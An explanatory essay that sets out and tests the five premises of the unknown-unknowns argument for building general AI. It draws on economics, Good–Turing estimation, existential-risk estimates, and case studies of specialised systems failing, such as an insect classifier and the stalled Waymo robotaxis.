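# The Unknown-Unknowns Argument for Building General AI

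## The argument, its premises and its terms

The unknown-unknowns argument is one of the reasons people give for building general artificial intelligence (general AI, or AGI), meaning an artificial system, at about human level or above, that can do or learn to do tasks across many unrelated domains. Proponents argue that nobody can identify in advance all the problems humanity will face, so it is a mistake to rely only on machines built for the problems already identified. They argue that a general system could respond to the rest. The idea is older than the phrase and has roots partly in economics and the philosophy of science. Most of the dispute is over whether generality is what helps against surprises.

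The Antarctic ozone hole is a useful case for testing the argument. In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that large amounts of ozone were vanishing over Antarctica. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, they had monitored the gas since 1957–58 and found that levels over two research stations had been dropping each spring, when the sun returned, since the mid-1970s. The cause was chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and industrial solvents. Chemists had already warned that these would thin the ozone layer slightly, and a NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since late 1978, but no one was looking for a deep seasonal hole over one continent.

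The usual story about the satellite is that NASA's data processing rejected the very low readings as errors, and the agency found the ozone hole in its own records only after the British paper came out. RealClimate (2017), a site run by climate scientists, calls that story "mostly true, but not quite", so it should not carry much weight. It still raises a fair question about what kind of system would have caught the hole sooner. Better software would have needed a rule for a pattern nobody expected. The people who did catch it could ask whether an odd reading came from the instrument or from the sky, which counts in favour of generality, but they also relied on a long, single-purpose record of one gas, which counts against it.

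### Known and unknown unknowns

A known unknown is a possibility that people have listed but whose outcome or probability is uncertain. A traveller, for example, knows that the flight may be cancelled but not whether it will be. An unknown unknown is a problem or condition that nobody has listed, so nobody has given it a probability or prepared for it. The Antarctic ozone hole was one in 1980, when people had listed "damage to the ozone layer" but not "a hole over Antarctica every spring". Anyone who counts unknown unknowns has to say how specific the listed possibilities must be, because an entry as vague as "something goes wrong with the atmosphere" makes almost any surprise look foreseen.

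Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous on 12 February 2002, when he was asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He distinguished what we know, what we know we do not know, and "the ones we don't know we don't know", and added that the last category tends to hold the difficult ones. People in US defence procurement were already using the phrase by the late 1960s, often enough to shorten it to "unk-unks".

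The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction much earlier, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. House fires are one example, and an insurer can pool them. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is nearly unique, as when a firm decides whether to launch a new kind of product.

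Knight's uncertainty is wider than unknown unknowns, though writers sometimes treat the two as the same. Knight's business owner has an opinion about what will happen and roughly how likely it is, and lacks only a record to base it on, so most of what the owner faces is a known unknown. Knight comes closest to unknown unknowns when he adds, "for completeness", occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

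Knight also listed ways of dealing with uncertainty, several of which are relevant to the argument for general AI. People can pool cases, leave decisions to those best suited to bear them, gain more control over the future, predict it better, spread losses so that they ruin nobody, or avoid uncertain lines of business. Spreading losses takes much less foresight than prediction, which requires some idea of what to predict. A family's savings, for example, help after a disaster even if nobody had thought of it beforehand.

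### Specialised and general systems

A specialised system is designed or trained for a stated set of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is an example. A general system can do, or learn to do, tasks across many unrelated domains, including tasks its makers did not have in mind. People are the familiar example, since one person can learn chess, nursing and Portuguese.

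In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) says that skill at a task is the right measure of success if, and only if, we just want a system to handle the task as first specified. In that case, a specialised system is enough. Skill is the wrong measure if the system must cope with situations its creator did not plan for, adjust to changes without further human help, or serve some other purpose later. The unknown-unknowns argument amounts to the claim that civilisation as a whole always needs systems of this second kind.

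The word "general" often covers two properties, breadth and adaptability. Breadth is the number of different tasks a system can already do, so a phone with two hundred apps is broad. Adaptability is the ability to reach good performance under new conditions, measured by the time, data and losses it takes. Suppose two drivers move from Lyon to London. If one drives safely on the left after a day, while the other needs a month and dents two doors, the first is more adaptable. Adaptability also has a scope, which is the range of new conditions a system can adapt to. For example, adapting quickly to new roads would be little help in piloting a submarine.

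Having many skills is poor evidence that a machine can adapt. Chollet uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so when a person plays well we can infer an ability to learn, which would be useful for other tasks too. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have done the learning. A machine with a thousand skills may likewise owe all of them to what its programmers learned.

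### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Important problems will arise that nobody has listed.
2. Systems built for listed problems fail on unlisted ones.
3. A general system can handle many of the unlisted problems.
4. Nothing cheaper or safer gives the same cover.
5. The gain from that cover exceeds the harm that a general system may do.

The conclusion is that we should build general AI. Advocates tend to state only one or two of the premises, which makes the argument look shorter and safer than it is.

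Premises 1 and 2 establish only that specialised systems leave a gap. Premise 2 requires that these systems fail outside their list often enough, and on things that matter, but not that they always fail. Premise 3 is that a general system could solve many of the unlisted problems. Here "general" has to include the ability to learn as well as breadth, because an unlisted problem may call for a skill that nobody thought to build in. Since the premise requires only "many", a system that solved half of these problems would satisfy it.

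Premise 4 is a comparison, and it is easy to lose sight of. Let N be the number of important unlisted problems over some period and L the average loss from one that goes unsolved. Let g be the share of them that people would solve with general AI, and a the share that they would solve with the best alternative. If C is the extra cost of building general AI and H the expected harm from it, the argument needs

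N × L × (g − a) > C + H.

Suppose people with general AI would solve eight surprises in ten, and people with specialised tools would solve seven. Only the one extra surprise in ten then counts as a benefit of general AI. The inequality can't be used for calculation as it stands, because unknown unknowns by definition have not been given probabilities, and H also includes surprises. But it does show where each premise enters. Someone who rejects premise 4 because the alternative is just as good is saying that g − a is about zero, in which case the size of N and L no longer matters.

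### Where the argument comes from

The oldest strand comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Whether this ended in Utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted that medicine and information retrieval would make giant strides every month, and guessed 1978 as the date. These were already widely recognized problems, but he added that the machines would also need to make useful political and economic suggestions to make up for problems their existence had created, such as unemployment, and overpopulation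 once disease was gone.

The famous version came a few years later, in Good's (1966) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defines it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and the first of them would be "the last invention that man need ever make". This is the strongest form of premise 3, because if people never need to invent anything again, they can leave every later problem to the machine, foreseen or not. Quotations often omit the condition that ends the sentence, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. That condition is most of premise 5. Good also thought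 it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

Surprise is the main point for the physicist David Deutsch, though Good says little about it. In a talk in Oxford, Deutsch (2005) argued that no precaution can avoid a problem we do not yet foresee, so a civilisation must be able to repair harm as well as avoid it. He remarked that medicine would achieve little if it gave up on cures and only taught people how to avoid injury. He proposed carving two statements in stone, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble", but qualified the second by saying that we survive only if we create the relevant knowledge in time.

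*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a summary of Deutsch's views on the forum LessWrong, argues that problems are unforeseeable in principle, and not just hard to foresee, because the growth of knowledge changes the course of events. On this account, past forecasts by clever people failed because getting them right depended on ideas that nobody had yet had. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview with Deutsch, Sam Harris infers that we also cannot foresee how we will solve these problems. This matters for premise 2 because if we cannot say what the solution will look like, we cannot build the specialised tool for it in advance.

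In his talk, Deutsch describes people as the creators of knowledge and says they need matter, energy and evidence. He does not argue for building a machine. He makes the link to AI in a later essay, where he mentions the rapid progress that we hope will follow once we create artificial thinkers (Deutsch 2019). In the same passage, he notes that human thinkers existed for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing because, on his account, they used their thinking to imitate one another. This is awkward for premise 3, since it suggests that a general capacity can go unused for a very long time.

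Peter Voss, an AI developer, argues for building general AI in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002). He lists cost, lead time, reliability and "the lack of adaptability to new and unforeseen situations" as what holds specialised systems back in the market. He proposes a general system, which we should judge by its ability to acquire knowledge and skills, regardless of how much it starts with. Voss treats generality and adaptability as the same thing. He writes of the degree of "generality", with "adaptability" in brackets after it, and uses a single scale that runs from hard-coded responses through a dog's learning to a human's. On that usage, premise 3 is close to true by definition, and the main question is whether anyone can build such a system and with what trade-offs. Voss acknowledges that if Deep Blue's designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic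 and diagnose illness, it would not have become chess champion, all other things being equal.

Laboratory leaders have since turned the idea into a programme. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long described its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. "Everything else" implicitly includes problems that no one has yet identified. But the examples usually given with the slogan, such as disease and energy, are known problems, for which a specialised system may be enough. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, is a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

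### Two arguments it is often mixed with

In the same paper, Voss makes a related argument about cost, which is that a general system lets designers solve a problem once instead of once for each domain. This could be true even if we had a complete list of future problems, because it concerns the cost of dealing with them. Conversely, general AI could cost more than all the specialised systems together and still be worth having as cover against surprises, much as a household can reasonably pay for insurance that it expects to lose money on. Evidence that general models are expensive to train therefore counts directly against the cost argument, but only makes C larger in the unknown-unknowns argument.

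The other related claim is that general AI is inevitable, either because companies and states are competing to build it or because generality will emerge as developers make their models larger. This forecast gives no reason to want general AI. If it is correct, the five premises lose most of their practical use, since nobody is deciding whether to build general AI. People who confuse the forecast with the argument can move from saying that general AI is coming to saying that we need it, without having argued for either.

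The main objections are to premises 3, 4 and 5. Critics argue that coping with surprise takes adaptability, which may not be the same as generality. Bacteria, for example, are highly adaptable but not general at all. Other objections are that people with tools they can modify as needed already provide much of the protection against unforeseen problems, and that general AI would itself create such problems.

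## How likely unanticipated problems are, and what flexibility is worth

Few people deny premise 1, that important problems will arise that nobody has listed. It is harder to say what share of future problems these will be. If the share is tiny, specialised systems may be enough even though they fail on every unlisted problem. Nobody can count unlisted problems in advance, but statisticians can estimate a similar quantity, the chance that the next case will be of a kind never seen before.

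### Estimating the chance of something new

Turing and Good worked out the method during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist has been trapping butterflies and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species missing from the collection. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of species caught exactly once divided by the number of butterflies caught. In general, the estimate is K₁/n, where K₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of cases.

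To see why we count the kinds seen once, suppose that a given butterfly in the collection had been caught last. It would have been new to the naturalist only if no other butterfly in the collection belonged to its species. So K₁/n is the share of catches that would have been new if they had come last. On average this slightly overestimates the chance that the next catch will be new, because the next catch has to differ from all n butterflies, not just n − 1. With 40 cases the excess is less than one percentage point.

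Suppose a city has records of 40 past emergencies. Of these, 28 belong to kinds that came up at least twice, such as floods and warehouse fires, and the other 12 are each the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next emergency will be of a kind new to the city is 12/40, or roughly 30%. The city can calculate this without knowing what the new kind will be.

Forty cases is a small sample, though. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the Good–Turing estimator's average squared error in the least favourable case at between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n cases. With 40 emergencies, a typical error could be as large as 0.12, so the true chance could easily be 0.18 or 0.42.

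Emergencies also don't meet the method's conditions very well. The usual error bounds, set out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assume that cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. But one earthquake can cause a fire, a dam failure and an epidemic, so these emergencies aren't independent. The distribution also changes, since a city's records from before it had electricity contain no blackouts. If technology is adding new kinds of emergency faster than it used to, the estimate will be too low.

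Even with independent draws, the estimate can have a large relative error. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), its ratio to the true value does not converge to one for every distribution, and no other estimator achieves this without some restriction on the distribution. When surprises are rare, for example, every kind of emergency in the city's records might have come up at least twice. The estimate would then be zero, even though a new kind could still occur.

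The estimate also depends on how finely the city sorts its emergencies. Suppose three of the 12 unique cases are a chlorine leak, an oil spill and an explosion at a paint factory. If the city files all three under "industrial accident", they stop being unique and the estimate falls to 9/40, or about 0.23. No statistical rule determines the right sorting. For the unknown-unknowns argument, the useful one would put two emergencies in the same category when the same preparations work for both.

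Finally, planners sometimes list emergencies that have never happened. Many cities have plans for a nuclear attack, though few have suffered one. The share of problems that are unlisted should therefore be smaller than the share that are new, perhaps much smaller if planners have been imaginative. The estimate also counts trivial and ruinous surprises equally, whereas premise 1 is about important problems.

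### Ord's estimate of unforeseen risks

There are no past cases of the worst disasters to count, so Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used his own judgement in *The Precipice* (2020) to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe. He means an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or, for example, a collapse from which it never recovers. He put the total chance in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 30 for "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", which are human-made dangers not on his list. That is the same as his figure for engineered pandemics, over thirty times his figure for nuclear war, and a third of his figure for AI that does not share human aims. The comparison with AI matters for premise 5.

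The unforeseen category covers only human-made dangers, because Ord uses a separate argument to limit the risk from natural ones. Our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower, and Ord puts it at less than 1 in 2,000 per century. This limit includes natural dangers that nobody has discovered, provided that the risk has not been rising. So if premise 1 is true of extinction-level problems, it is mainly because people keep creating new ones.

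Ord explained his 1 in 30 estimate to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in the podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He did not go lower because people discovered many of the risks on his list very recently, and anyone asked 50 or 100 years earlier would have struggled to predict them. He was less sure he could defend not going higher, but he agreed with a suggestion that a hundred years is fairly short, and added that people may well get better at reducing all kinds of risk. One interviewer wondered what could be left once the list had covered computers, the life sciences and physics.

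To illustrate how recently these risks were discovered, the book imagines asking scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the risks it covers. Scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938 or seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s, and genetic engineering came in the 1960s. A scientist had suggested in 1896 that humans could cause global warming, but it was not widely recognized as a risk until the 1980s.

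This is better evidence for premise 1 than the city's records, because it concerns what people had listed and not just what had already happened. But none of the catastrophes that the scientists of 1930 would have left out has happened. Ord now considers them likely enough to worry about, so the exercise is only as good as his estimates of their likelihood.

*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the most recently noticed dangers in Ord's table tend to have the highest probabilities. The author thinks the most likely reason is that technology keeps producing worse dangers, in which case the unlisted ones may be worse still. Another possible explanation is that people overestimate dangers they know little about, and lower their estimates as they learn more. If so, we should lower our estimates of both the known and the unknown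 risks. The author is not persuaded by this explanation, arguing that most of human history is a poor guide to a civilisation with present-day technology, but is no more than 50% confident in the essay's main argument.

Pamlin and Armstrong, whose 2015 report the essay cites, gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for unforeseen risks means anything from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate falls well below the range, which suggests that the criticism is fair.

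In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord returned to the book's estimates for climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in both directions. He gave no new figures, saying that none of the old ones had "moved that far", and did not discuss unforeseen risks.

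The unknown-unknowns argument depends on the share of problems that are unforeseen. The closest figure in Ord's work is the share of total risk that comes from unforeseen problems, which is about a fifth. Neither this figure nor the Good–Turing estimate can fix the share of problems precisely, but they make it hard to treat unlisted problems as negligible. That is enough reason to ask how much being ready for them is worth.

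### What flexibility is worth

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1930s. George Stigler's *Production and Distribution in the Short Run* (1939) describes it for factories. A specialised plant makes its product very cheaply at one rate of output, but the cost of each unit climbs steeply if output rises or falls. A flexible plant never quite matches that lowest cost, but its unit cost stays nearly level over a wide range of output. An owner with steady orders should build the specialised plant, while one whose orders vary may do better with the flexible one. A firm can get some of this flexibility by relying less on machines and more on labour.

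Stigler's owner is dealing with a known unknown. The owner knows that customers will order bottles next month, but not how many. A bottling plant that runs efficiently at half speed is little help if everyone switches to cartons, because its scope of adaptation covers only changes in quantity.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps took a more abstract approach that does not require anyone to list in advance what might change. He studied how people choose between menus of options when they will pick one option from the menu later. For example, you might choose a restaurant today for a dinner several months away. If you know you will want fish, a menu with fish and steak is no better than one with only fish. If you strictly prefer the menu with both to either dish alone, you must be unsure what you will want.

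Kreps proved that anyone whose choices between menus meet some mild conditions behaves as if they valued each menu x by the formula

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), with the maximum taken over the options b in x.

Here s is a possible future state, and U(b, s) is how good option b would be in that state. A menu's value is the sum, over all states, of the value of its best option in each state. As a made-up example with two states, fish is worth 4 in the first and 1 in the second, while steak is worth 1 in the first and 4 in the second. A menu with only one of these dishes is worth 5, and a menu with both is worth 8. Adding pasta that is worth 3 in both states leaves the value at 8, because pasta is never the best choice.

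The pasta example shows that the number of options is a poor measure of flexibility. An extra option has value only if it would be the best choice in some situation that might arise. Likewise, a machine's thousandth skill adds no protection against surprises unless some possible surprise would require it.

Kreps derived the future states in the formula from people's choices between menus, so he did not have to start with a list of those states, which we lack for unknown unknowns. In 1992 he reinterpreted the result as a model of unforeseen contingencies. Nehring (1999) likewise connected the preference for flexibility with "anticipated unforeseen contingencies", meaning that people expect surprises without knowing what they will be.

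But the same choices can fit very different sets of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who has three possible options and always prefers a longer menu. One explanation has three states, in each of which a different option is worth 2 and the others are worth 1. Another has three states in which the options are worth 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Under both, longer menus are worth more and menus of equal length are worth the same, yet the two explanations have no state in common. So we can't tell from the choices which possibilities the person has in mind.

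Dekel and his co-authors solved this by letting menus include lotteries, such as an even chance of the second or third option. The two explanations then predict different choices. In one of their examples, adding a lottery to a menu leaves the menu's value at 5 under the first explanation but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. More generally, they showed that the set of states is essentially unique if the person's later choices between lotteries follow expected utility theory. The size of that set then measures how uncertain the person is about the future. They also dropped Kreps's assumption that an extra option never does harm, since people sometimes want to commit themselves or avoid temptation.

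Dekel and colleagues themselves ask whether any of this captures unknown unknowns. In their model, a person who cannot list the events that might happen may still have a full view of how well each choice could turn out. For instance, someone might keep savings with no idea what the next emergency will be but a fair idea of how useful money would be in it. If the person actually foresees all the possible payoffs, it is doubtful that anything important is unforeseen. If the person only behaves as though they foresee them, the surprises may be real. Dekel and colleagues "remain agnostic" between these readings.

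In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver show that comparing the menu people choose with what they later pick from it can sometimes reveal that they completely overlooked a possibility. A diner who would have given up nothing to keep soup on the menu, but then orders it, probably never considered that they might want it. This check works only after the diner has ordered, and only if soup was still on the menu.

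Under the unknown-unknowns argument, it can be reasonable to build general AI for its flexibility without listing the problems it will be used on. But the argument still requires some estimate of how well general AI would handle a surprise. We have centuries of experience with using money in emergencies, and much less with using general AI.

### A worked example

The trade-off is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose specialised systems score 100 on every listed problem and 0 on every unlisted one, while a general system scores 90 on listed problems and 60 on unlisted ones. If u is the share of problems that are unlisted, the average scores are:

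- specialised systems: 100(1 − u)
- general system: 90(1 − u) + 60u

The general system does 10 points worse than specialised systems on each listed problem and 60 points better on each unlisted one. It breaks even when there are six listed problems for every unlisted one, or one unlisted problem in seven. If the share of unlisted problems is smaller, specialised systems are better.

The city's estimate that a 0.30 share of problems will be unlisted is about twice the break-even share. At 0.30, specialised systems score 70 and the general system scores 81. If the estimate was too high, the general system's lead shrinks. At 0.18 it leads by only 85 to 82, and at 0.10 specialised systems lead by 90 to 87. The share could be as low as 0.10 if the city's planners had already thought of most of the new problems.

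The result depends just as much on the general system's score of 60 on unlisted problems. If that score were only 20, the general system would break even when a third of all problems were unlisted, and at u = 0.30 it would lose by 69 to 70. Premise 1 can help us estimate u, but the score on unlisted problems is the subject of premise 3. The example also leaves out anyone who might step in when the specialised systems fail, and any harm the general system does.

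Premise 1 is a good reason to invest in flexibility, but it doesn't establish what should supply it. The same scores could describe a team of experienced emergency staff or a large reserve fund, and premise 1 would support either equally well. People who take unforeseen risks seriously have also suggested responses that don't obviously call for general AI. Ord wrote that we cannot work on such risks directly but may lower them through broader efforts to build "a world that takes its future seriously", and Pamlin and Armstrong recommended better monitoring, risk assessment, research and international coordination.

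## Why systems built for listed conditions fail outside them

Premise 2 is that systems built for listed problems fail on unlisted ones often enough to matter. There is good evidence that many do, but it is less clear that they fail because they are specialised.

### The closed-world assumption

The designer of a specialised system usually begins by fixing the states it can tell apart, the actions it can take and its goal. In chess, the states are the positions of the pieces, the actions are the legal moves, and the goal is checkmate. The designer then looks for a rule that picks the best action in each state, by training the system on examples or programming a search. This method relies on the closed-world assumption that nothing outside the chosen states, actions and goal will matter.

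Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, imagine a chess game in which the rook starts to move like a bishop partway through. What a chess program had learned about good moves and positions would then be useless, and at best it would need extensive retraining. The program has no state that represents a change in the rules, so it would keep planning as if the rook still moved the old way.

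Designers can't avoid this by listing everything. Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives two reasons. First, nobody can write down all the conditions for an action to work. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs a tail pipe with no potato in it. Second, a learned model's error rate is roughly proportional to its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

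Dietterich uses "unknown unknowns" for whatever a system's model leaves out. This meaning is wider than the one in premise 1 because it includes things people know about, such as potatoes, that the car's software does not represent. In a later talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) distinguishes what a system can represent, what its designer knows and what is possible. If a system fails on something its designer knew about, a longer list would have helped. Only failures on things the designer did not know about can involve unknown unknowns in the sense of premise 1. Dietterich thinks large models trained on very broad data can represent nearly everything designers know, although what they have learned may be unreliable. Such breadth would prevent many failures, but mostly ones that somebody could have listed.

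### Errors that look like normal answers

Dietterich's research group trained a vision program to identify stream insects, which biologists count to find out what has polluted the water. The program learned from 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds and was about 90% accurate on those kinds. But a net dragged through a stream also collects twigs, leaves and other animals, and the United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects. The program assigned every image to one of its 54 kinds, so it would have identified even a twig as an insect. When the group considered using the program on real samples, they realised that unless they found a way to reject such images, twigs would be included in the count with nothing to signal the error.

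The program's stated confidence may not help either. A modern neural network typically gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using the formula

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ),

where ℓₖ is the score for category k. Suppose a network knows three insects, and real specimens usually score about 5 for the right one. A twig scores −2 for the first insect and −6 for each of the others. These are all terrible matches, but the formula gives the first insect a probability of 96%, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. There is no probability left over for "none of these".

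The group tried having the insect program reject images when its confidence was low. Even with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. In a later test with 80 familiar image categories and 20 new ones, two standard methods for spotting unusual data did no better than guessing when applied to a network's internal features. Using the network's highest raw score, before conversion to probabilities, worked better. This method ranked a new object as stranger than a familiar one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In other experiments that Dietterich reviews, the figure was between 73% and 91%.

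He thinks these networks are more sensitive to the absence of familiar features than to the presence of new ones, because they learned only features that separate their training categories. A network could therefore classify an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant.

Systems that control machines can also fail to detect their own errors. Suppose engineers require a driverless car to stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records show that the distance never fell below two metres, so nobody learns that the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stood still.

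### Tuning for the expected disturbances

Optimising a system within its closed world can make it more fragile outside it. The best solution often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, which is where Dietterich thinks the model is most likely to be wrong. For example, the cheapest bridge that can carry 40 tonnes may not carry 41.

Carlson and Doyle's theory of "highly optimized tolerance" describes a related pattern, in which tuning a system to withstand the disturbances its designers expect leaves it vulnerable to others. A standard example is a forest whose owner puts firebreaks where sparks are most common, which leaves it vulnerable to fires that start elsewhere. Dietterich uses the theory to explain why engineered systems are "robust yet fragile".

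Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strip of forest covers 100 hectares and has room for three firebreaks. Each fire burns the whole plot it starts in. Lightning causes all the fires, and 95% of them start in the western 30 hectares. The owner therefore divides the west into three plots of 10 hectares and leaves the east as one plot of 70. The average loss per fire is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 70 = 13 hectares. With four equal plots, the average would be 25 hectares.

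Then a campsite opens in the east, and half of all fires start there. The tuned layout now loses 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 40 hectares per fire, while the equal plots still lose 25. Like Stigler's flexible factory, the equal plots depend less on a forecast and do worse when the forecast is right, but they are no more general than the tuned ones. The owner of the tuned forest could also move a firebreak from the west to the middle of the eastern plot, which would cut the loss to about 26 hectares per fire. So the owner's losses stay high only while the layout stays fixed.

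### Game strategies under changed rules

In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested how existing strategies perform when the rules of a game change. Their first game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

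They took 30 strategies from a public library and had every pair play 100 rounds, first with these payoffs and then with each of 20 altered sets. They did not redesign the strategies for the new payoffs. Their robustness score for strategy i under change j is its average result against all the others:

rᵢ(j) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ Aⱼ(i, m), summed over all opponents m ≠ i.

Here n is the number of strategies and Aⱼ(i, m) is the result of i against m under change j. The results of two opponents add up to 1, so 0.5 is a draw. A strategy counts as robust if its 20 scores vary little and stay close to its score before the changes.

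Scores shifted significantly for 27 strategies at the 99% confidence level and for one more at the 95% level. The two exceptions were Appeaser, which switches its move whenever the opponent defects, and an adaptive version of Tit for Tat. Scores varied most for strategies that always cooperated or always defected, from about 0.35 to 0.65. They varied very little for Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

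The kind of change to the payoffs mattered as much as the strategy. Multiplying them all by 100 had no effect, because it left the players' incentives the same. But when a lone cooperator earned more than a lone defector, and mutual cooperation still earned more than mutual defection, the more cooperative strategies did much better than before.

Tit for Tat's steady score does not show that it coped with the changes, because the score only measures a player's points relative to its opponent's. A player who copies the opponent's previous move can cooperate against a defector at most one more time than it defects against a cooperator, so the two players' totals stay close whatever the payoffs are. One of the changes gave both players 20,000 points when their moves differed and 60 when they matched. Every strategy scored 0.5 under this change, even though two players who always cooperated would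 have earned 60 points a round instead of 20,000.

The second game was two-player poker, with ten strategies and 1,000 hands per pair. The score was a player's final share of the money. Kejriwal and colleagues tried five rule changes:

- players swapped hands before showing their cards
- the ranking of hands was shuffled
- the ranking of card values was shuffled
- the deck contained only tens and above
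- players had fewer betting options

Most of these rule changes had little effect. Swapping hands changed the results of a pairing by about 0.09 on average, and restricting players to going all-in or folding after the first shared cards changed them by about 0.07. Strategies that simply called or raised were the most sensitive. A player that chose its moves at random had the highest average score, which Kejriwal and colleagues attribute to its having no pattern for a rule change to disrupt. But it was already doing well before any rules changed, when one of the more elaborate strategies won only 24% of the money against it, so weak opponents may explain much of its success.

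These experiments support the modest form of premise 2. Many strategies are sensitive to some changes in the rules, but the stable ones were not general, since Tit for Tat uses a memory of only one move and the random poker player uses none.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of the intersection (Fortune, 2025). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), and resumed it the next day.

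Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But under a procedure introduced early in Waymo's deployment, a car would occasionally ask a remote employee to confirm its decision, and the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. Replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

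Such a system can become overloaded quickly. Suppose, for example, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. They can keep up with 30 a minute indefinitely. If 60 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting. A car that requests help then will wait half an hour.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. Waymo also accepts that its slow replies contributed to the congestion. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, describes cars stuck at the same intersections because none would proceed without a visual signal. That can't be the whole explanation if the cars crossed 7,000 dark intersections, as Waymo reports, but this figure doesn't give a failure rate without the number of cars that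 stalled.

Unlike the insect program, the cars did register that they were unsure. The failure was in the fallback, the people who take over when a specialised system meets a case it cannot handle. Waymo had planned for a car needing help at a dark signal, but apparently not for so many cars needing help at once. Public accounts don't settle whether anyone there had thought of this and considered it unlikely, so it may not have been an unknown unknown even for Waymo.

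Waymo then updated its fleet's software to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also planned to improve its emergency procedures, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The update made the cars better at one specific problem without making them more general.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. This is evidence for premise 2, since fixing the earlier problem had not prepared the cars for flooding. It is poor evidence for premise 1, because the Cyprus Mail article had mentioned concerns about earthquakes and floods almost a year earlier.

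### What coping with change requires

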